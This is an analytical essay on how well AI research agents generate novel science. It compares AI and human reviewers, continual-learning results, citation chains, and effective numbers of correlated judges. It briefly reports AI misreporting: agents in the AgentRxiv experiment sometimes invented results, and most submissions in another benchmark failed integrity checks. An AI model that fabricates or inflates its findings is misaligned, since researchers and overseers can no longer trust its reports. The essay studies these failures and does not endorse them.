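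The organisers had also adjusted the judges' instructions using ICLR papers with known human scores. The three models' scores still differed widely, averaging 2.30 for GPT-5, 3.0 for Claude and 4.23 for Gemini. On average, GPT-5's scores differed from the human ones by 0.91 points, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73, which is more than half the scale. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the authors had reported only their positive results.

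Gemini's record is a good reason to check its scores against human ones, but it doesn't discredit the alphaXiv judges, which were probably newer Gemini models. The gap also exaggerates Gemini's error somewhat, because papers that Gemini had overrated were more likely to reach the human reviewers. And some of the overrating would cancel out in a comparison between the agents' papers and human preprints.

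The human reviewers also noticed a weakness that a score for rigour would miss. Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who reviewed for the Agents4Science conference, said in Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* that the papers she saw were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". She thought AI's technical skill could hide poor scientific judgement. But the conference had no human-written papers for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

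### ScientistTwo and its two AI reviewers

Google's *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) did have human papers to compare with. The researchers gave a system of agents 107 problems, each taken with its code from a paper accepted at a leading machine learning conference, and had it look for a better method for each. The system found one for 86 of the problems and wrote a paper on each of those methods.

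Two AI reviewers scored the results on a 10-point scale. The system had used one of them, ScholarPeer, to revise its drafts, but had never used the other, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer.

| Source of the problems | ScholarPeer: human papers | ScholarPeer: ScientistTwo | Stanford: human papers | Stanford: ScientistTwo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
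| ICML 2026 spotlights | 6.9 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 5.7 |

Torres (2026), in *No. 027*, points out that the main evaluation of ScientistTwo is AI reviewing AI and writes that the system's papers scored higher than human ones from all three conferences. But the Stanford reviewer scored the ICML spotlights, a selection of that conference's best papers, 0.4 points higher than ScientistTwo's papers, while ScholarPeer scored ScientistTwo's papers 0.7 points higher.

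The revisions help explain the difference. Over two rounds of feedback from ScholarPeer on the ICML problems, ScholarPeer's average score rose from 5.2 to 7.6, while the Stanford reviewer's rose only from 5.6 to 5.7. The share of papers the Stanford reviewer would accept rose from 49 to 73.5 percent after the first round, then fell to 69.4 percent after the second, though ScholarPeer's score rose by another 0.7 points in that round. ScientistTwo's averages also leave out the 21 problems on which it failed, while the human averages include the human papers on those problems.

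Nam and colleagues also had nine experienced human reviewers compare the 33 papers from the NeurIPS problems with accepted human papers, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 means equal. The overall score was 3.0. The reviewers preferred ScientistTwo's choice of baselines and benchmarks (3.5) and slightly preferred the human papers' methods (2.9). Of the two AI reviewers, the Stanford reviewer had given the same 33 papers a lead of 0.1 points and ScholarPeer a lead of 1.1. The human result was much closer to that of the Stanford reviewer, which ScientistTwo had not used.

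That is encouraging for model judges that play no part in writing the papers, though the Stanford reviewer has also made mistakes. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, it was the most lenient reviewing tool available to two research agents, and it recommended accepting early drafts of papers that ended up as rejects.

The human check also cost little compared with the rest of the project. ScientistTwo spent about $3,800 on each paper, far more than paying an expert to read one for an afternoon would cost. For Agent alphaXiv, a similar panel could read about 30 of Lab 1's papers beside their matched preprints, preferably with the code in front of them.

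## Judging whether the studies contained new ideas

The human preprints scored only 0.39 points higher on novelty, according to two judges that read only the text. For a more concrete comparison, the organisers counted how many of the agents' 125 core studies on continual learning, the community's largest topic, introduced something new and how many solved a problem. They did the same for 166 papers on continual learning that major machine learning and language conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026.

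### Continual learning

Training adjusts a model's weights to suit the latest examples, and those same weights hold what the model learned earlier. A model that learns to answer medical questions and then trains on legal ones will often get worse at medicine, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Retraining on the old and new data together would prevent it, but that takes a lot of compute for a large model, and the old data may be gone.

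The usual remedies are to mix some old examples in with the new ones, to discourage changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, or to freeze the model and add a few new weights for each task. All of them involve a compromise, because a model that hardly changes can't learn much.

Suppose a model learns three tasks and scores 90, 88 and 85 percent on them just after learning each one. At the end it scores 60, 75 and 85, so its final average is 73 percent and it has lost an average of 21.5 points on the first two tasks. A new method is worth having if its final average is higher than that of the best existing method, known as the strongest baseline, under the same conditions.

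Maier gives these results:

| | Agent studies | Accepted human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. With 125 studies, the 95 percent interval around the agents' 20 percent runs from about 14 to 28 percent.

Most of the agent studies diagnosed a problem in a testbed (an experimental setting) that the agents had built themselves, and offered no solution. In an invented example, an agent makes up 500 facts about imaginary people, trains a small model on them in five batches, and finds that the model has lost most of the first batch by the end of the fifth. The measurements may be sound, but researchers already know that models lose earlier facts when trained on new ones. They also can't easily compare the result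 with others, because nobody else has used those 500 facts.

A new phenomenon was enough for a study to qualify, so the count wasn't biased against diagnosis. Four-fifths of the agent studies didn't report even a new phenomenon. Maier adds that when agents and humans asked the same question, only the humans turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others in the field could use.

Limited computing power may explain some of the gap in fixes that beat the strongest baseline. An agent has to run that baseline to beat it, which can be impossible on a laptop, whereas it can build its own testbed small enough to run there. This explanation is weaker for the other row of the table, because a new metric or problem setting needs very little computing power.

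### How much selection could explain

Conference reviewers had selected the 166 human papers from a much larger number of submissions, while the 125 agent studies had gone through no such selection. They tend to favor new methods that beat old ones, so the human submissions they rejected probably contained fewer such methods. Human authors also tend to leave failed experiments unpublished, while the agents wrote theirs up.

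Of the agents' 125 studies, 25 (20 percent) had something new and about 14 (11 percent) had a winning fix. If a conference accepted the best quarter, or 31 studies, and its reviewers made no mistakes, all 25 new studies could get in, making up at most 81 percent of the accepted papers. The 14 with a winning fix would make up at most 45 percent.

The agents' best possible result depends on how strict the conference is. ICLR's recent acceptance rates were 27.4 and about 32 percent:

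| Share accepted | Studies accepted | Most that could have something new | Most that could have a winning fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 40 | 63% | 35% |
| 27.4% | 34 | 74% | 41% |
| 25% | 31 | 81% | 45% |
| 20% | 25 | 100% | 56% |

Selection could in principle explain most of the gap in novelty, or all of it at a very strict conference, but it can't explain the gap in winning fixes. To match the human papers' 76 percent, a conference would have to accept all 14 winners and no more than 18 of the 125 studies in total, about one in seven.

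Real reviewers are nowhere near that good. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* cites two experiments in which the NeurIPS conference had separate committees judge the same papers. About half of the papers accepted by one committee would have been rejected by another. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, that share would have been three-quarters. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When two independent reviewers compared the same pair of papers, they preferred the same one 61 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

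A more realistic guess is that a paper with something new is three times as likely to be accepted as one without. Selection would then raise the share of agent papers with something new from 20 to 43 percent. If we work backwards from the accepted human papers, about 75 percent of human submissions would have had something new, compared with 20 percent of the agents' papers. If a winning fix also tripled a paper's chances, about 51 percent of human submissions would have had one, compared with 11 percent of the agents' papers. The factor of three is invented, but it would have to be far larger to close either gap.

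Rejected human papers would have been a better comparison, or at least a useful second one. ICLR makes its rejected submissions public, so the organisers could have counted new methods and winning fixes in those too.

The human papers' wins may also not all be real. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) describes an audit in which an American company had AI agents try to reproduce all 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026, another leading machine learning conference. Among the 92 papers that made at least five claims the agents could check, the agents reproduced more than 40 percent of the claims in only 34, and more than 80 percent in only eight. Missing files and outdated software caused some of the failures, but others were more serious. One paper's main selling point was that it trained only 0.77 percent of a model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31 percent trained.

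Some of the 76 percent would therefore probably fail a careful check. The agents' 14 fixes might fail one too, because serious criticisms often overturned a conclusion at the agents' own journal.

### Errors the agents found in human papers

alphaXiv has made two claims in the agents' favour that the continual learning comparison leaves out. The first is that they found significant errors in published human research.

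That is easy to believe, because published papers contain many errors. 程 also describes a system built on GPT-5 that checked papers from top AI conferences and journals for objective mistakes. It flagged an average of 4.7 per paper, and at least one in 99.2 percent of papers. About 31 percent of the NeurIPS papers and 24 percent of the ICLR papers had an error that could affect how readers interpret the results. alphaXiv had some experience checking papers, because it had launched a challenge with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to reproduce ICML 2026 papers with coding agents.

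But the errors that AI systems report aren't always real. According to a widely shared post in November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026, *In defense of astrophysics*) asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, to look at a few in papers he knew. One was a statement that simulations matched observations, which Torrey thought was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence. Claude's correction was barely readable and relied too heavily on one calibration that the field generally avoids. The advertised scale was also misleading, because Claude had screened about 50,000 papers for things like plagiarism and chatbot text but examined only 659 in detail.

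alphaXiv's claim is therefore worth as much as the checking behind it. A correction by the original authors would be strong evidence. An agent's script that gives a different number from the published one is a good start, but someone has to find out which of the two is right. Even a confirmed error isn't a new idea, although it can lead to one if it reopens a question that people thought they had settled.

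### Results the agents reached first

alphaXiv's second claim is that agents reached results that human papers later reported, on self-distillation and on feature reproducibility. It is unclear which papers alphaXiv had in mind. Both subjects were busy in autumn 2026, and the value of the claim depends heavily on which result the agents reached.

In self-distillation, a model learns from a "teacher" copy of itself that sees extra information, such as a reference solution, and scores each word or word fragment the "student" copy produces (Robert and Qader, 2026, *One Symptom, Three Levers*). The method takes less compute because it needs no larger model. Its main failing is collapse, in which the model gradually reasons in fewer ways. Robert and Qader wrote in August 2026 that collapse already dominated the field, so an agent that reported it in September would have found nothing new.

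*E²-OPSD* (October 2026) describes a different failure. A teacher that has read the answer gives guidance that the student can't fully learn, and the training keeps pushing the student towards more varied output until useful exploration turns into a lasting mismatch. An agent that had described this in September would have been ahead of the human researchers. The paper also gives a remedy that improves the model's reasoning, a step that most of the agents' continual learning studies lacked.

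Sparse autoencoders break a language model's internal activity down into thousands of patterns called features, in the hope that each one stands for something recognisable. Feature reproducibility is the question of whether autoencoders trained on the same model find the same features. If they don't, researchers can't be sure that any one set belongs to the model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose in which about 70 percent of features differed between training runs that used different random seeds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats the instability as a familiar problem. An agent that noticed it in autumn 2026 would have been repeating a finding published a year earlier.

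*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* has a more surprising result, which is that the features that matter most to a model reappear less reliably than features overall. In five models, only 5 to 11 percent of the 50 most important features recurred from one run to another, compared with 47 to 63 percent of all features. The cause was a few extremely large values in the models' activity, which different autoencoders divided up in different ways. When the researchers removed the direction that those values dominate, 73 to 99.5 percent of the top features recurred. An agent that had worked this out before November would have made a real discovery.

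Anyone can check the dates, since the agents' papers and traces are public. The traces matter because the agents could search the web and might have read an early version of the human work. A match with a later human paper is at least better evidence of a new idea than a match with an older one. Torres (2026) makes this point in *No. 028* about AI-Newton, a system that worked out Newton's second law and the conservation of energy from raw data without any prior knowledge of physics. The result validated the system but was not a discovery, because people already knew these laws.

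With 936 studies in crowded fields, a few such matches would also occur by chance. Two well-documented cases would show that an agent can sometimes reach a publishable result early, but they would be weak evidence about the typical study, for which the continual learning figures are a better guide.

### Giving agents a researcher's question

The alphaXiv agents chose their own hypotheses, so their lack of new ideas could mean that they chose badly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* avoided this problem in summer 2026 by using assigned questions, in what its researchers call shadow evaluations. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, and an author of each submission graded the result.

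One question was how the personas a language model adopts are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how a model for tabular data can detect that new data no longer resemble the data it learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of API credit, and access to GPUs and the web.

The human authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The papers got 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, at least as high as their scores for quality, clarity or significance. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tried their most ambitious idea first, tested it on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets, and dropped it when the test failed. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them.

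The agent on the tables question tried six approaches, rejected all of them within fourteen hours, and then argued that no detector of this kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called this "proof by example". The alphaXiv agents made the same mistake in 68 percent of their abstracts with null results. This may well be one reason for the lack of new ideas, because an agent that treats one small failed experiment as proof will discard good hypotheses along with bad ones.

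Both agents finished with more than half of their API credit unspent, so neither was short of money. The researchers repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for a full-size experiment. It made no new contribution either.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders had their own solutions in mind and knew that an agent had written the papers. The core team discloses that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the team published the reviews and most of the logs, and the colleagues it surveyed beforehand gave the agents a median 30 percent chance of at least a weak accept, so the failure was not certain in advance.

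Larger tests have produced similar results. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, tested seven leading models on 36 long research and engineering tasks. The best solutions mostly adapted or combined known techniques, and really new methods were rare. In *Into the Unknown*, the nine agents worked on follow-up questions that the original papers' authors had confirmed were still open, and none of the 135 submissions met all the test's conditions. Most failed on integrity, though, so the result is weak evidence about whether the ideas were new.

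### What scientists thought of model-generated ideas

It helps to judge ideas separately from experiments, because a bad experiment can obscure a good idea. The survey of 6,749 scientists that Evans described did this, and Bao and colleagues give the full design. They used a model to extract the central puzzle from each of 121,640 preprints, removed any hint of the authors' own hypotheses, and asked 26 language models to propose new ones. Each author who took part rated five of these hypotheses from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, likelihood of being true, and their own willingness to pursue them. After the team removed careless responses, 5,259 scientists remained.

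Hypotheses from models that reason at length before answering were as varied as those of the human authors, whereas simpler chat models kept producing similar ones. But the scientists didn't rate human hypotheses for comparison, so the survey can't show whether people have more novel ideas. They also knew that a model had written the hypotheses they rated. Bao and colleagues left out arXiv, and with it most computer science, so the results are a poor guide to machine learning.

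Scientists' preferences may also hold back new ideas. The respondents' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended more than twice as much on how likely it seemed to be true as on how novel it was. They were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, even though they rated these less novel.

The survey mainly gives reason to distrust model judges. No judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' on any question, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The judges also rated the models' hypotheses as more novel than the human authors'. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the models' hypotheses an average of 6.67 and the humans' 4.36. If the Gemini judges in the alphaXiv comparison also favored models' work, the human lead in novelty was larger than their ratings showed.

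Even experts can overrate an idea that hasn't yet been carried out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises two earlier studies by Si and colleagues. Experts at first rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones, 5.64 against 4.84. After researchers carried out a set of ideas, the novelty ratings fell by 1.05 points for the AI ideas and 0.01 for the human ideas. Overall ratings fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and 0.63 for the human ideas. The continual learning comparison used finished studies, so it avoids this problem.

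### Why mathematics went differently

In the same autumn, AI solved famous open problems in mathematics. Torres lists two results from November 2026. OpenAI proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two large *n*-by-*n* matrices grows as *n* to the power 9/4. Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the functions that describe how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Solving such problems takes more than rearranging known results in an obvious way, so AI systems can evidently produce new ideas, which raises the question of why the alphaXiv agents produced so few.

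Google's ScientistTwo, which also worked in machine learning, found a better method for 80 percent of its problems, compared with 11 percent for the alphaXiv agents on continual learning. Better models explain part of this gap, but they are probably not the main reason for it. Compute probably mattered too, but the agents in the shadow evaluations had a budget similar to ScientistTwo's and didn't use it effectively.

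People also chose ScientistTwo's problems for it, and mathematicians had long since decided that their open problems were worth solving. The alphaXiv agents started with only a broad topic, and small differences in such instructions can matter. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) built a system that invents its own questions and found that changing the one or two sentences that set the research area was associated with large shifts in the questions' topics. Models can also add to a published paper when they are given one to start from. Schwartz and colleagues obtained an extension that was not in the original for 923 of their 4,452 economics articles.

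A good question isn't enough, however, because the agents in the shadow evaluations had one and still failed. They had no dependable way to tell whether they were getting closer to an answer. ScientistTwo had a score for each attempt, and a system that writes proofs in Lean has a program that rejects every wrong step. Such a system can fail thousands of times and keep the one attempt that works. Lean would also not accept six failed attempts to build a detector as proof that one is impossible. Having a way to check answers therefore seems to explain the difference in results best, followed by the choice of question. alphaXiv could test this by giving half of its laboratories a fixed continual learning benchmark and a baseline to beat, and letting the other half choose for themselves as before.

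People still have work to do after a proof has been checked. Torres points out that OpenAI's Lean version of the matrix result covers only calculations without division, while the theorem in the paper allows division. Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that division can save at most a constant factor here, so the exponent should be the same. Alpöge's proof is harder, because no one understands it yet. A group of mathematicians has started a public project to simplify it, write a version that people can read, and study its new mathematics.

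## Whether the agents built on each other's work

Agents on a shared server can catch each other's errors, as the journal's editor did, but the larger hope is that one study will build on another. The clearest test would compare these agents with a second group of 936 that had the same models, budgets and topics but couldn't read one another's papers. The published accounts don't mention such a group, so the best evidence on what the community added comes from citations between studies and from smaller trials.

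### How deep the citations went

Suppose study C cites study B, which cites study A. C ends a chain of two citations, so its depth is 2. B's depth is 1 and A's is 0. If agents extend each other's results, chains should get long. For example, A might report that a small model forgets old facts, B might identify the weights responsible, and C might use that finding to prevent the forgetting.

But chains also form by chance. If A, B and C are published in that order, and B and C each cite one earlier study at random, B has to cite A, and C will cite B half the time. That creates a chain of two citations even though nobody has built on anything. With 936 studies that each cite one random predecessor, the average depth would be about six citations. A chain that long can look like a research tradition, so the observed depth means little until it is compared with a random baseline.

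Maier reports that the agents' citation chains were no deeper than those in a random baseline. He doesn't give the depths or explain how the organisers built the baseline, which matters because the baseline depends on the number of references per study.

Some agents may still have built on others' work. If a few agents extended recent studies while many cited the same popular early ones, the long and short chains could average out to the depth expected by chance. The chains would also miss any agent that reused another laboratory's code without citing it. But if most studies had extended earlier ones, the chains should have been clearly deeper than expected by chance.

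Human scientists who use AI also seem to build less on each other's work. *AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) describes a *Nature* analysis of 41 million papers in which scientists who adopted AI tools published three times as many papers, but the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5 percent and researchers' engagement with one another's work fell by 22 percent.

### What happened when agents saw each other's scores

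The organisers also ran controlled trials in which some agents could see how well others were scoring. According to Maier, these agents crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. He gives no figures for the size of the effect.

An early lead is often due to luck. Suppose ten agents each test a different method on 100 questions, and every method would get 60 percent right in the long run. The best of the ten scores will be about 67 or 68 percent on average. Agents that see this score may all switch to the top-scoring method, even though it is no better than their own. Switching can also be a mistake when the lead is real, because a method that starts at 55 percent might reach 90 with a week's work, while one that starts at 60 might never get past 70.

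Language models seem especially prone to settling early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had 50 rounds to delegate work to one of two peers, one of which was better. Over 30 runs, agents typically committed to one peer within the first few rounds, and it was often the worse one. A standard algorithm that occasionally retries the less-tested option mostly settled on the better peer.

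*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) had groups of agents search a simulated landscape for its highest point. The agents gathered in one area by the middle of the game. Their payoffs of 84 to 91 were close to the 97 to 100 achieved by a statistical search method, but they got near the peak in only 25 to 54 percent of cases. A group that crowds together can therefore get a good average result and still miss the best one. A different initialisation raised the success rate to between 62 and 76 percent.

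Hiding the scores would keep more methods in use, but ten agents that can't see a failure may each spend a day repeating it, and a better method will spread slowly. One compromise is to delay access, as in Station, a research environment for agents that Du and Chung (2026) describe in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* Station keeps each new agent away from the others' work for its first 20 time steps, out of a maximum of 150. Du and Chung leave open how much each part of the design contributes.

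A server could also publish each score with its margin of error. In the example above, a score of 67 out of 100 has a 95 percent interval of about 57 to 75 percent, so the other agents could see that the leader may be no better than they are.

### AgentRxiv and its single score

Sharing papers had worked well in an earlier and much smaller experiment by Samuel Schmidgall, one of the two leaders of the alphaXiv study. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) gave an automated laboratory the single goal of finding better ways to prompt a small OpenAI model to solve MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The laboratory's agents wrote 40 papers, and before each one they read five of their earlier papers and five from arXiv. In a second version they could read only arXiv papers, and in a third, three laboratories worked at once and shared their papers.

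| Set-up | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model before the experiment | 70.2% |
| One laboratory without its earlier papers | 73.8% |
| One laboratory with its earlier papers | 78.2% |
| Three laboratories sharing papers | 79.8% |

When the agents had no access to earlier papers, their progress nearly stopped after about ten papers. With access, they combined and revised their own techniques, and their best method solved 22 more problems than the best one found without access. This is fairly good evidence that the agents built on earlier work, although Schmidgall and Moor ran few repetitions and picked the highest scores on the same 500 problems.

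The evidence for using several laboratories is weaker. Three laboratories solved only eight more problems than one and spent $280 instead of $92, partly because they sometimes tried overlapping ideas. They reached 76.2 percent accuracy after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. But seven is probably the count for each laboratory. If so, the three had written about 21 papers between them, and they reached that accuracy sooner but with almost as much work.

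Agents can build on earlier work more easily when every paper reports its result using the same fixed score. An agent that reads two papers can tell which method did better, change that method slightly and find out within hours whether the change helped. It doesn't have to decide whether the question is worth asking. The alphaXiv agents studying continual learning mostly built their own testbeds, so a later agent often couldn't tell whether one result improved on another.

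This is consistent with the trials in which visible scores caused crowding. AgentRxiv's search engine ranked papers by how closely they matched a query, so agents did not see a leaderboard, though they could read the accuracies in the papers. Small refinements also improve prompting methods, so working on the current best one can keep producing gains for a long time. Schmidgall and Moor found that the better methods were mostly variations on existing ones. They also had to check the code and output behind each reported accuracy by hand, because the agents sometimes invented results.

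### New mathematics without a coordinator

Agents have also built on each other's work in harder problems. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes an open platform where agents worked on the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. The answer is 12 in three dimensions but unknown in eleven. Agents asked each other how to improve the best arrangement so far. One agent found a better way to measure how far an arrangement was from working, which led it to search a larger family of arrangements and find one with 604 spheres.

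Torres (2026), in *No. 023*, lists an August 2026 paper by Stephen Chung, Wenyu Du and William J. Wesley in which agents from different model families found new mathematics without a central coordinator. The agents worked in Station, chose their own approaches and built a shared literature. They found new Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, and new kissing arrangements in eleven dimensions, which matched the count of 604. They also produced theorems and explanations, which make the results easier for others to extend.

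A community of agents can evidently accumulate knowledge without a central planner. But people chose these problems, and a program can check whether 604 spheres overlap, so an agent could verify another agent's arrangement before extending it.

### The drift towards familiar questions

Most of the alphaXiv agents had no such check on whether their research was worth doing. The organisers said that agents drifted towards familiar topics and small variations on existing benchmarks, and that questions assigned by humans mattered. Times Higher Education also reported that the agents still need human guidance.

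Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is good. They gave Station's agents the main questions from three papers chosen for talks at ICLR, withheld the findings and turned off web access. The agents rediscovered 62.7 percent of the findings on average. An OpenAI system in which one agent directs the others rediscovered 15.4 percent with the same total experiment time.

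The agents did worst, at 41.9 percent, on the question of how a type of neural network represents time. The original researchers wanted to explain how the network's memory worked, but the agents often tried to improve it, because that gave them a clear number to raise.

Station had two measures against such drift. A supervisor agent held the others to their research proposals for a fixed period, and every 50 time steps each agent had to reconsider its work from a human researcher's point of view. When Du and Chung removed both measures for a question about whether a game-playing system plans ahead, the share of findings the agents recovered fell from 75.8 to 57.9 percent, and the agents became less likely to build on earlier discoveries. Chung had co-written the original paper on that question, which may have helped the team set the task up well, but any such advantage applied to both versions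 of Station.

Even with these measures, the agents spent much of their effort on questions of little interest to people. One of the original paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' other proposals and gave three-quarters of them a 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they dwelt on minor details.

In another task, the agents did build up an explanation in steps. They studied how one language model can pass a preference for cats to another through lists of numbers. The second model learned from the lists through an add-on. The agents found that medium-sized add-ons passed on the preference best and traced this effect to a few patterns in the second model's early layers. They then got a large add-on to pass on the preference by training it only in those layers. Human researchers had independently reported the first two findings, but the last appears to be new.

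The drift may be common among research agents. Tang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared 37,802 ideas from agents with human papers that started from the same literature. The agents' ideas were more alike and stayed closer to their sources. When the agents departed from earlier work, they usually recombined known methods instead of asking a new question.

### Why ten reviewers can count for little more than one

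An agent building on another's study also needs to know whether the study is sound. The organisers said that reliable signals of quality did not emerge on their own. Even approval from many agents can be unreliable, because agents with the same blind spots will approve the same faulty studies.

If each reviewer misses 30 percent of serious flaws and the reviewers err independently, the chance that ten reviewers all miss a given flaw is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. If instead every reviewer misses the same 20 percent of flaws, and each independently misses one in eight of the rest, each still misses 30 percent overall. But adding reviewers soon stops helping, because none of them catches the shared 20 percent.

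| Reviewers | Flaws all miss, independent errors | Flaws all miss, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 20.0% |

A standard formula converts *n* reviewers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. In the example with a blind spot, *ρ* is 0.58, and the ten reviewers are worth 1.6 independent ones.

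That correlation is realistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

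Copies of one model add even less information. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 30 rough numerical estimates from the same small model typically carried as much information as 1.1 independent estimates, compared with 1.65 for 30 estimates from different models. Models from the same family did not make clearly more similar errors than other models, perhaps because nearly all of them learn from similar text.

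Review panels that mix model families, like MoltJournal's, may therefore help less than their designers hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all been wrong together.

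Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But majority votes by the three leading models from different companies were slightly more accurate than those of the larger panel, at 93.3 percent against 91.5 percent. These tests used short questions with known answers, so the figures for reviewing research could differ. An agent deciding which study to extend would still learn more from rerunning the study's code than from one more favourable review when it already has nine.
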